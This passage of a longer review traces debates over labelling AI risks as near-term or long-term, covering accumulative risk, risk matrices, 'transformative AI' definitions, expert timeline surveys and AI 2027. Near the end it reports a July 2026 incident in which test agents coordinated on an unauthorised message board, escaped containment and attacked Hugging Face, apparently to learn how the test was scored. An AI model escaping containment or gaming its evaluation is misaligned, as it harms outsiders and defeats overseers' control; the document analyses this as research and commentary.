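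In her illustration, set in 2040, personalised propaganda has made reasonable public discussion nearly impossible, and surveillance is so common that people censor themselves. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. The world economy has split into rival American-led and Chinese-centred blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they read or hear, governments struggle to restore order. Governments are also too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

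This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, and most of its ingredients are on ordinary lists of near-term issues. If it is possible, gradual harms are not always limited. Futurists had ranked superintelligence above biased or intrusive software because extinction would be incomparably worse. But if surveillance and disinformation could also contribute to a permanent collapse, the size of the stakes is no longer enough reason to rank superintelligence first. People would have to work out how much each problem adds to the danger, which is much harder.

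Kasirzadeh did not estimate how likely her scenario is. One objection to it is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replied that the modern world is highly connected, and gave the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, as an existential catastrophe must be. The trigger in her scenario, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is difficult to tell how much of the outcome is due to the slow damage that came before.

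She also considered the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replied that the complexity is realistic, and is a reason to monitor for warning signs and build simulations. That is fair, but it means the tools for testing the hypothesis largely do not exist yet. She left open how to recognise a critical threshold. She saw no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That seems right as far as it goes, since neither has much direct evidence.

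Kasirzadeh said explicitly that some social harms have no existential implications, and she did not want to drop work on superintelligence. She thought the two kinds of existential risk needed different safeguards. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommended central controls on advanced AI, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she wanted regulators in many sectors to share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system.

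Other philosophers have found the distinction useful. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh drew heavily on it to argue that many people who debate AI safety think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise.

### A risk matrix and its politics

By 2023 the dispute had become much more public. AI experts and public figures had signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and critics had attacked it as speculative, distracting or self-serving. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, thought this dispute would puzzle professional risk managers. A chemical company, for example, may face spills this year and the end of its business model in twenty years. A competent board plans for both, even if different executives raise them.

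Sætra and Danaher suggested borrowing the risk matrix from company boards. It is a chart that places each risk by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They tentatively placed runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They rated bias as extremely likely, with a lower impact than extinction. The environmental cost of data centres was also very likely, and they thought its impact could be called medium or low compared with that of an industry such as construction. Managers can then reduce each risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. A company could therefore accept that extinction from AI is possible and still decide to do nothing about it for now.

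The matrix improves on the two-period scheme by leaving out dates. A person can't dismiss a risk merely by calling it long-term, and has to say that it is unlikely or that it would not be so bad.

But likelihood differs from certainty in Prunkl and Whittlestone's sense. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike fairly well, and it is low, but nobody can estimate the chance of runaway AI nearly as well. Putting runaway AI in the "low" column treats a lack of evidence as a low probability, and two people who agree about the evidence could choose very different columns. Sætra and Danaher acknowledged that existential threats are extremely hard to evaluate with traditional methods, and that a proper assessment might put every item somewhere else.

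The choice of scale also matters, because almost everything else looks moderate on a chart that includes human extinction. Bias received a lower rating only relative to extinction, and that comparison might seem irrelevant to a person serving a longer sentence because of a faulty score.

Sætra and Danaher anticipated something like this complaint. They distinguished between evaluating a particular risk, which means judging how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and the politics of risk. The politics concerns the effects of discussing a risk at all, including whose worries get attention, who gains influence, and which futures start to seem normal. Some scholars doubt that the two can be separated, because they see the idea of measuring risks objectively as political.

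Much of the argument since 2016 makes more sense with the distinction between politics and evaluation in mind. Crawford wrote that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, and Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni that a risk could be serious even if it was decades away. Neither point answers the other, and both could be right, because Crawford was writing about politics and Dafoe and Russell were writing about evaluation.

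Sætra and Danaher hoped that people who object to talk of extinction could use the matrix to state their case, for example by arguing that others give unlikely risks too much weight when attention is scarce. But they doubted that everyone would agree to this. The linguist Emily Bender had written that those worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had linked such worries to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Critics who believe this are unlikely to help fill in the matrix. Sætra and Danaher saw perhaps a slim chance of a truce, in which both sides might support the same regulation, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military AI, for different reasons.

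People can make the political objection and still accept that long-term risks exist. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, but they objected to making AGI the centre of the debate. On the AlgorithmWatch website, they warn of "false precision", in which arguments that imitate mathematics hide how little anyone knows about the future. They also warn of an "illusion of neutrality", since almost everybody wants humanity to survive, and a focus on survival can therefore look impartial even though it draws attention away from other problems. A risk matrix could encourage both mistakes if people forget how rough its numbers are.

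An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is more hopeful about cooperation. It calls the choice between present and future harms a false one, arguing that each kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating AI as a whole. That is plausible while the question is whether to regulate, but the two sides may become rivals again once a regulator has to decide how to divide its staff's time.

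### In defence of the old labels

The main argument for keeping "near-term" and "long-term" is that the four dimensions often go together. In 2020, AI much more capable than existing systems seemed far off to many researchers, there was little evidence about it, and its imagined effects were extreme. A short name for that combination is useful, just as "winter weather" is useful even though a day can be cold without being wet. Prunkl and Whittlestone conceded that the dimensions are not independent, since anyone who wants to study very large effects may have to accept speculative questions.

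The labels also roughly describe how people have organised themselves, since they overlap with the ethics and safety camps that Roytburg and Miller mapped. And they mark a real disagreement about how much future people matter. If one person puts the living first and another gives equal weight to people born in a thousand years, they still disagree even if both are called societalists.

The critics accept much of this. Baum considered the two factions a generalisation but traced them to sincere differences in ethics and in attitudes to evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought it useful to acknowledge that researchers had different priorities, and kept "near-term" and "long-term" as labels for the ends of their axes. Sætra and Danaher called the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary", yet used the terms "short-term" and "long-term" throughout. Kasirzadeh, who conceded the least,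 granted that separating existential from social risks by scope and severity had some practical value, but considered it unsound to treat them as unrelated.

They object to drawing conclusions about an issue from its label. A reader who knows that people call autonomous weapons near-term can infer something about who studies them and how advanced the technology has to be, but not how many people the weapons could kill or how long the consequences would last.

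The defence also depends on the dimensions staying correlated. In 2020, a reader who saw loss of control called a long-term risk could fairly safely infer that it involved AI well beyond anything in use and that the evidence for it was thin. In late 2026, the label still suggests how bad the outcome could be, but the other two inferences might be wrong.

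## Did "medium-term" and "transformative AI" avoid the problem?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tried two ways of improving on the near-term and long-term labels. Some added a "medium-term" period between the two. Others classified AI systems by how much they would change society instead of when they would arrive, and called the most consequential kind "transformative AI".

### A period in the middle

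In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), Parson, Re and colleagues at the UCLA School of Law saw a wide gap between research on AI's immediate effects and research on existential risk. They chose to work in that gap partly because others were already doing excellent work on both sides of it.

In 2019, companies were mostly fitting AI into decisions that people already made, such as those of doctors and stockbrokers. Parson and colleagues saw no reason to expect that pattern to last. They thought AI might take over a familiar task on such a large scale that its effects would be different in kind. It might also bring things that nobody controls, such as market outcomes, under deliberate control, or do things that nobody does yet. Their examples include AI that coordinates production on a larger scale than any company, AI that replaces some functions of courts or legislatures,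 and AI that manipulates people into healthier living or into obedience.

This greater scale separates their middle range from the near term, and human control separates it from the long term, since AI in the middle range is not "self-directed or independently volitional". The two boundaries use different criteria, so a small system that escapes human control is hard to classify. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem near-term by scale but arguably long-term by control.

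In a 2020 version of the argument with the same title, Parson explained why the medium term is hard to study. Researchers can observe the immediate effects of AI, and they can reason about a superintelligence by assuming abilities so great that social and political conditions hardly matter. Neither method works in between, where much depends on how people respond. This difficulty seems to explain the gap better than the lack of a name for it does. Parson and colleagues proposed studying the companies, governments and individuals who decide how to develop and use AI, and what each wants.

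### Baum's medium-term hypothesis

Seth Baum, who had tried to reconcile presentists and futurists in 2018, hoped that the medium term might give them a shared subject. His 2020 paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, listed six things that people might mean by near, medium and long term: the date, how feasible the AI is, how certain people can be about it, how capable it is, how large its impacts are and how urgent it is.

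Seth Baum's "Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society" defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that its developers have a clear path to building and deploying without a major breakthrough. It defines long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as everything in between.

Baum knew that mixing feasibility with capability would make the dates less distinct. The US military planned to keep flying B-52 bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed 2020 AI in one and never replaced the software, the bomber would still be running near-term AI in the 2050s. Some of the expert estimates he cited put human-level AI, which he defined as long-term, less than 25 years away. Near-term AI could therefore still be in use long after long-term AI had arrived.

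Baum's "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that in some intermediate period, AI and the issues it raises are important from both the presentist and the futurist perspective. He did not argue that this period matters most. Autonomous weapons are one of his examples. The weapons of 2020 could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians, but medium-term ones might, which would matter to presentists. These medium-term weapons could also feed an arms race towards more advanced AI, which would matter to futurists.

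Baum thought the medium term was more likely to be common ground for presentists and futurists if today's techniques and institutions lasted until someone built human-level AI. The alternative was what he called a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. If human-level AI took another 500 years, presentists would be unlikely to care about most of the wait.

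His evidence was mixed, and strongest for governance, because institutions tend to last. The UN Security Council still has the five permanent members it acquired after the Second World War, and bodies that governments set up for AI in 2020 might also survive until AGI arrives. He was less sure whether rival developers would cooperate. For companies, much depended on whether research towards AGI would make money along the way, which would give them a reason to resist regulation. That condition now looks largely met, since companies that aim to build AGI sell access to their language models.

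Baum argued mainly about what presentists and futurists should find important, given their values. He did not ask any of them what they thought of the medium term, though he admitted that their actual reactions mattered more for reconciling the two groups.

### Defining AI by its effect

Holden Karnofsky had already proposed a category of AI that was not tied to a time period. In May 2016 his organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and needed to say which AI it meant. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

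He added a more detailed definition, because the short one left so much to judgement. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that people come to regard as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
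- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" or "superintelligence" for practical reasons. A funder wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and can leave aside whether a machine would have humanlike consciousness. He also thought AI could change the world without matching people at everything. A system that generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, even if it were poor at most other tasks. Its risks might deserve attention even if they differed from those of a superintelligence.

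In a later note, Open Philanthropy wrote that most people misunderstood the definition and missed how large a change he meant, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. By those measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

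Open Philanthropy also supported work on the middle period. *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) acknowledges its generous grant to the UCLA project. A funder worried about extreme risks could evidently see value in both approaches.

### Degrees of transformation

Other writers soon used "transformative" for different things. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions. One, from a 2018 article by Michael Horowitz, described a middle category based on ability, covering AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Meanwhile, consultants and the White House were describing AI as already transforming finance and American life.

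Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought all these uses should have one thing in common, which they called "practically irreversible change". A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They then distinguished three levels by how broad and how extreme the change could be:

- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
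- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did.
- *Radically transformative AI* could also change measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

What Karnofsky called transformative is radically transformative on this scale. Two papers about "transformative AI" may therefore concern very different amounts of change.

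The levels can include current technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance tools could permanently alter policing and privacy, which would make those tools narrowly transformative. But they left out racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing in a footnote that such problems were largely reversible because humanity had made much progress on them in the past century. By that reasoning, a biased sentencing score is not even narrowly transformative. The argument is weak, because past progress does not guarantee that future harm can be undone. Prunkl and Whittlestone left that question open.

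### An AI office worker

Suppose a company sells an AI system that can do most office work, such as bookkeeping, correspondence and insurance claims, for less than people charge, and most office jobs disappear within ten years. The system cannot do original research or physical work, so it is not generally intelligent. Its engineers used existing methods, and its customers decide what it does.

| Definition | Where the system belongs | What the answer depends on |
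|---|---|---|
| Parson and colleagues | Near-term at first, then medium-term | Whether it fills existing roles or changes how the economy works |
| Baum | Near-term | Whether building it took a major breakthrough |
| Karnofsky, short definition | Unclear | Whether the result compares with the industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky, detailed definition | Probably not transformative by jobs; perhaps by wages | Office work's share of the world's jobs and pay in 2016 |
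| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Probably transformative, but not radically | Whether the change is irreversible and reaches most of life |

Baum's definition gives the oddest result. It classes the office system as near-term, however many people lose their jobs, because building it took no breakthrough. Baum noted that Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had listed wide-scale job loss as a long-term issue. He considered defining long-term AI by its "large and transformative effects", which would probably include the office system, but decided against it, partly because the AI of 2020 arguably had such effects already.

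AI could also meet one of Karnofsky's two definitions without meeting the other, as he acknowledged. The condition about jobs concerns what AI could do, so a system that could do most of the world's work would meet it even if laws or wary customers kept it out of nearly every workplace, in which case society might change little.

He had good reason to tie that condition to the jobs of 2016. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, pointed out that people have probably automated more than 80% of the tasks that workers did in 1800. People keep finding new tasks, so a threshold such as "80% of human tasks" means little without a date.

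The definitions based on effects are still more useful here than the term "AGI". An official preparing for mass unemployment would learn little from hearing that the system is not generally intelligent. Asking whether it is "transformative" at least means asking how much will change, though people could disagree about the answer for years.

### Is "transformative AI" neutral about time?

Karnofsky's short definition contains no date, so transformative AI could arrive next year or in 2200. But in the same post he estimated at least a 10% chance of this within 20 years, and wrote that this view was important to giving the cause such high priority. The breadth of the term supported the forecast, because the more kinds of AI count as transformative, the more likely it is that one arrives early. He expected that AGI would probably count, but so would some less general systems, and he wrote that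 his views on timing relied on there being many possible paths.

Other researchers soon placed "transformative AI" under the old labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone included its effects on international security among their examples of what people meant by "long-term" issues. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI comparable to electricity could plausibly arrive within a decade, and hoped that researchers who thought radically transformative AI was centuries away could still discuss this level. Readers could easily mistake the levels for a timetable, although Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did not claim that AI would pass through them in order.

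Forecasters also began trying to date transformative AI, which is awkward because it is defined by its effects. Nobody in Britain could have named the year the industrial revolution arrived. Open Philanthropy's note partly addresses this by explaining that the effects of AI might be "locked in" well before most people felt them, just as the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810. But an observer in 1810 could not have checked that. A forecast that can be scored needs a more visible sign, such as an ability or a rate of economic growth, and it is then a forecast of that sign rather than of transformative AI itself.

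### Who uses the terms now

Economists are now among the main users of "transformative AI". *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) opens with "As we approach Transformative Artificial Intelligence", which presents it as something still to come. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the agenda's definition requires total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. Economists can measure that growth only after it has begun.

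In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attributed to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition happens over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions. His short definition doesn't include that condition. Their version made speed part of the meaning but still didn't specify a date.

The organisers of a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference in September 2025 described the technology by its abilities. They asked participants to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs the AI company Anthropic. It refers to millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in virtually all mental tasks and work 10 to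 100 times faster, which is far more than the imaginary office worker could do.

The organisers' choice made sense because economists who assume a transformation cannot ask whether it will happen. One participant, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. If those limits were severe enough, a "country of geniuses" would not be transformative in Karnofsky's original sense.

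People concerned with AI safety also still use "transformative AI". The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* page keeps Karnofsky's definition and stresses that the term refers to effects, not particular abilities. Governments have more often chosen other terms, such as "frontier AI". "Medium-term" now seems to be used mainly as an ordinary adjective, as when the AlgorithmWatch position paper mentions "mid-term" risks.

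Some forecasters now expect AI that outperforms people at nearly everything to arrive within the years that "medium-term" once referred to. Parson and colleagues had meant the middle range for AI that people still largely controlled. In an interview with Amii, a Canadian AI institute, Parson said his project looked at effects "five, 10, 20 years" ahead, which from 2019 means 2024 to 2039. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek reported that Amodei expected transformative AI by 2027, if not sooner.

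## What happened to "long-term" when forecasts moved closer?

Dario Amodei forecast transformative AI by 2027, which was an early date, but many other forecasters had also brought their dates forward. AI Impacts kept one of the longest consistent records of this shift. With academic researchers, it asked AI experts in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

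The survey called this point "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as the moment when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them, and to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers physical work, such as wiring a house, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

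*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported the 2022 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event happening. The surveyors fitted a curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves.

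| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Where they had published | Two leading machine learning conferences | The same two | Those two and four other AI venues |
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

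The date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved one year closer between 2016 and 2022, to 2060, and another 13 years closer in the following 14 months. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also gave 2060, based on a survey in late 2019 that used a somewhat different definition. Among people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this may have been chance.

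The forecasts probably changed mainly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the last two AI Impacts surveys, although the surveys cannot confirm this. In 2023 the new date was 24 years away, within the 25 years that Oren Etzioni had treated as the foreseeable horizon in 2016.

In 2016, the experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. The date for a 10% chance was later in both subsequent surveys. People who called human-level AI a long-term matter were describing the middle of a very wide range. Anyone who wanted to be ready for the 10% chance would have had nine years to prepare. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years.

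The surveys are better evidence of a change in forecasts than of a date for advanced AI, because small differences in wording produced very different answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median answer of 40 years when the surveyors asked how long it would be until machines had an even chance of doing every task. The median was 90 years when they asked first about particular jobs and then about all occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In 2023 the gap between the two forecasts was 69 years, more than five times the shift in the task forecast since 2022.

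The answers also depended on whether the surveyors asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the surveyors average the two.

Wording cannot explain the shift, because the main question stayed the same. The larger sample probably cannot explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as everyone else. But the forecasts for particular tasks changed surprisingly little. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and forecasts for 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The experts seem to have changed their general view of where AI was heading more than their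 expectations of what it would do next.

### Calculated dates and changed minds

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. She explained in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her measurable sign of its arrival was economic growth ten times faster than usual, which would double the economy every two and a half years instead of every 25.

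She estimated how much computation the human brain performs and assumed that a transformative AI model would need to be roughly comparable in size. She then calculated how much computing power the training would take, using the known relationship between a model's size and the data it needs. Finally, she estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

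In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She also gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, a probability she had previously given for 2036. The most important reason on her list was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought an AI that could automate most AI research would suffice, because it would help to build the rest. For example, if researchers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

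So part of the ten-year change came from choosing an earlier milestone. Some readers doubted that the earlier milestone would lead to the later one so quickly, because AI research also depends on computing power, which extra researchers would not supply.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked back at Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credited her with predicting the AI boom and thought her critics had mostly turned out to be wrong, but he no longer found her original date plausible. He wrote that current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that only people who expect today's methods to fail give later dates.

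Metaculus, a website where people publish and update predictions, recorded an even larger shift. Its users' typical forecast put the first general AI roughly 50 years away around 2020, and less than ten years away by early 2025. Under the question's unusual definition of general AI, one system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person, score well on academic and programming questions, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The robot requirement could delay the official date until years after AI had transformed office work.

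Two of the most cited researchers in the field publicly shortened their forecasts in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He then suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could take a few years or a few decades.

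In 2015 Ramez Naam objected that the famous people worried about AI were not AI researchers. That objection does not apply to Hinton and Bengio, but progress in their own field surprised both men, which is a reason to treat their new forecasts cautiously too. Grace and colleagues concede that subject experts often forecast badly and that their own respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

### A danger to people already alive

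Experts surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, when someone aged 40 at the time of the survey would be 85. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave 2047, when someone aged 40 in 2023 would be 64. With a nearer date, more of the people who might die in an AI catastrophe are already alive, so the case for preventing one depends less on future generations.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021, Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated what reducing existential risk would be worth to the United States, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. American government agencies were willing to spend around $4 million to save one American's life, so saving all 330 million Americans would be worth about $1,300 trillion. Shulman took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all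 causes in the next century. A programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth about $2.2 trillion.

The following year Alexander argued that people who care about the distant future and people who care only about the next few decades would usually support the same work to prevent human extinction. He thought most people would find it more persuasive to hear that they and everyone they know might die than a theory about trillions of future lives.

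Baum's futurists had relied on future generations to explain why a small chance of catastrophe should outweigh present harms. If only people alive today count, the stakes fall from trillions of lives or more to about eight billion. That is still enormous, but a tiny probability is no longer enough on its own to show that the risk outweighs present harms, and the details of the estimate matter more.

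| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Share of that chance the programme removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8,000 | $125,000 |

Well-run malaria charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. The programme looks better than that in the top row and worse in the other two.

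Surveys offer only weak evidence for the first column. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A specific cause cannot be more likely than all the causes together, so many of these numbers must be rough impressions. A quarter of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome no chance.

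The second column is even harder to fill in, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. Andrew Ng doubted that such research would help when he compared the problem to overcrowding on Mars. Nearer forecasts address his objection that the problem was distant, but not that he did not know how to work on it productively.

Counting only living people also gives a reason against delaying advanced AI for safety. If the AI would cure diseases, some people alive today would die because of the delay. A person who puts the worst off first might also still choose malaria nets over a programme in the top row. So the argument shows that a person can give AI risk high priority without holding any particular view about future generations, but not that AI risk should come first. This makes "long-term" a misleading name for the concern.

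### When 20 years became a long time

By 2025, "long" meant a shorter time in these debates than it once had. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in the headline of an essay that long timelines had "gotten crazy short" (Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*). By her account, people with "short timelines" before ChatGPT thought that extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

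Toner thought this had been a sensible disagreement. At the time, the claim that human-level AI might come before 2050 needed strong evidence, and she pointed to a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance by 2036. The description fits Holden Karnofsky's post on transformative AI.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses a forecast by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of a long timeline in the more recent debate. Erdil put the full automation of remote work at 2045, then 20 years away. Before ChatGPT, that forecast would have counted as short or close to it. At the short end of the recent debate, Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

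If preparation takes decades, as earlier advocates of short timelines argued, then even Erdil's date is a reason to begin preparing now. Anyone who still wants to wait needs a reason other than the date, such as doubt that early work helps or that the machines will be dangerous.

Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. A reader replying to *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had shortened mainly in technology circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought AI researchers might also be underestimating physics.

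### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Two days after Toner's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Alexander and three others. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By the end of 2027 the company's systems are far more intelligent than people. In one ending the systems kill humanity, and in the other the company slows down and regains control.

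Many readers took the 2027 in the title as a prediction, but the authors had different forecasts. In December 2024, one author's median date for AGI was 2032. He moved it to 2031 when the scenario came out, because two versions of the forecasting model behind it gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than people. His date stayed later than those partly because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. In July 2025, he moved it to 2033 after corrections to the model.

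*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the scenario's forecasters had slightly shortened their timelines and felt somewhat more confident in them. Their model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model relies partly on measurements of how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete.

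Revisions of a year or two in either direction are normal for this kind of forecast, which makes time a poor basis for classifying a risk. If the boundary between near-term and long-term were seven years, the author whose median went from 2031 to 2033 would have moved AGI from one class to the other in three months, with no change in what AGI might do.

These forecasts have clearly moved closer, but they also concern different events, so their dates are not competing answers to one question. Erdil's date is for the automation of remote work, Cotra's is for very rapid economic growth, and the AI Impacts surveys ask about machines that do everything better and more cheaply, including physical work. An Automated Coder could arrive decades before such machines.

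### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models that broke out of OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 had not reached any of these milestones, yet they behaved in ways that researchers had expected mainly from much more capable AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

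In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark treated the containment of AI systems as a long-term problem, one for machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The July incident was a containment failure involving less capable AI, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of human-level AI would not have warned anyone of it.

The agents' apparent motive also resembles reward hacking, one of the five accident problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. They classified the problems by where the design process goes wrong, and that classification describes the incident better than the 2015 division by time.

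The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can cooperate in an attack their developer did not intend, but not that they would resist being shut down or try to take power. OpenAI intervened, and the immediate damage was limited. Alan Woodward's objection that the models were doing what they had been told still has some merit, since this was a test of hacking. The agents were also pursuing test scores, which is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover than if they had been pursuing survival. But the claim that AI agents can escape from a test and harm outsiders can no longer be called "speculative" or "long-term".

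The incident helped bring extreme risks back into the news. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that September. Sinha attributed this to the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha thought both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype rested on misleading metaphors.

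That month President Trump proposed at the United Nations that people call the most advanced AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Nick Bostrom had used the word for machines far more intelligent than any person, but Trump applied it to technology that countries were already racing to build. If people adopt Trump's usage, it will be harder to tell warnings about today's models from warnings about much stronger machines.

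### Fast machines and slow institutions

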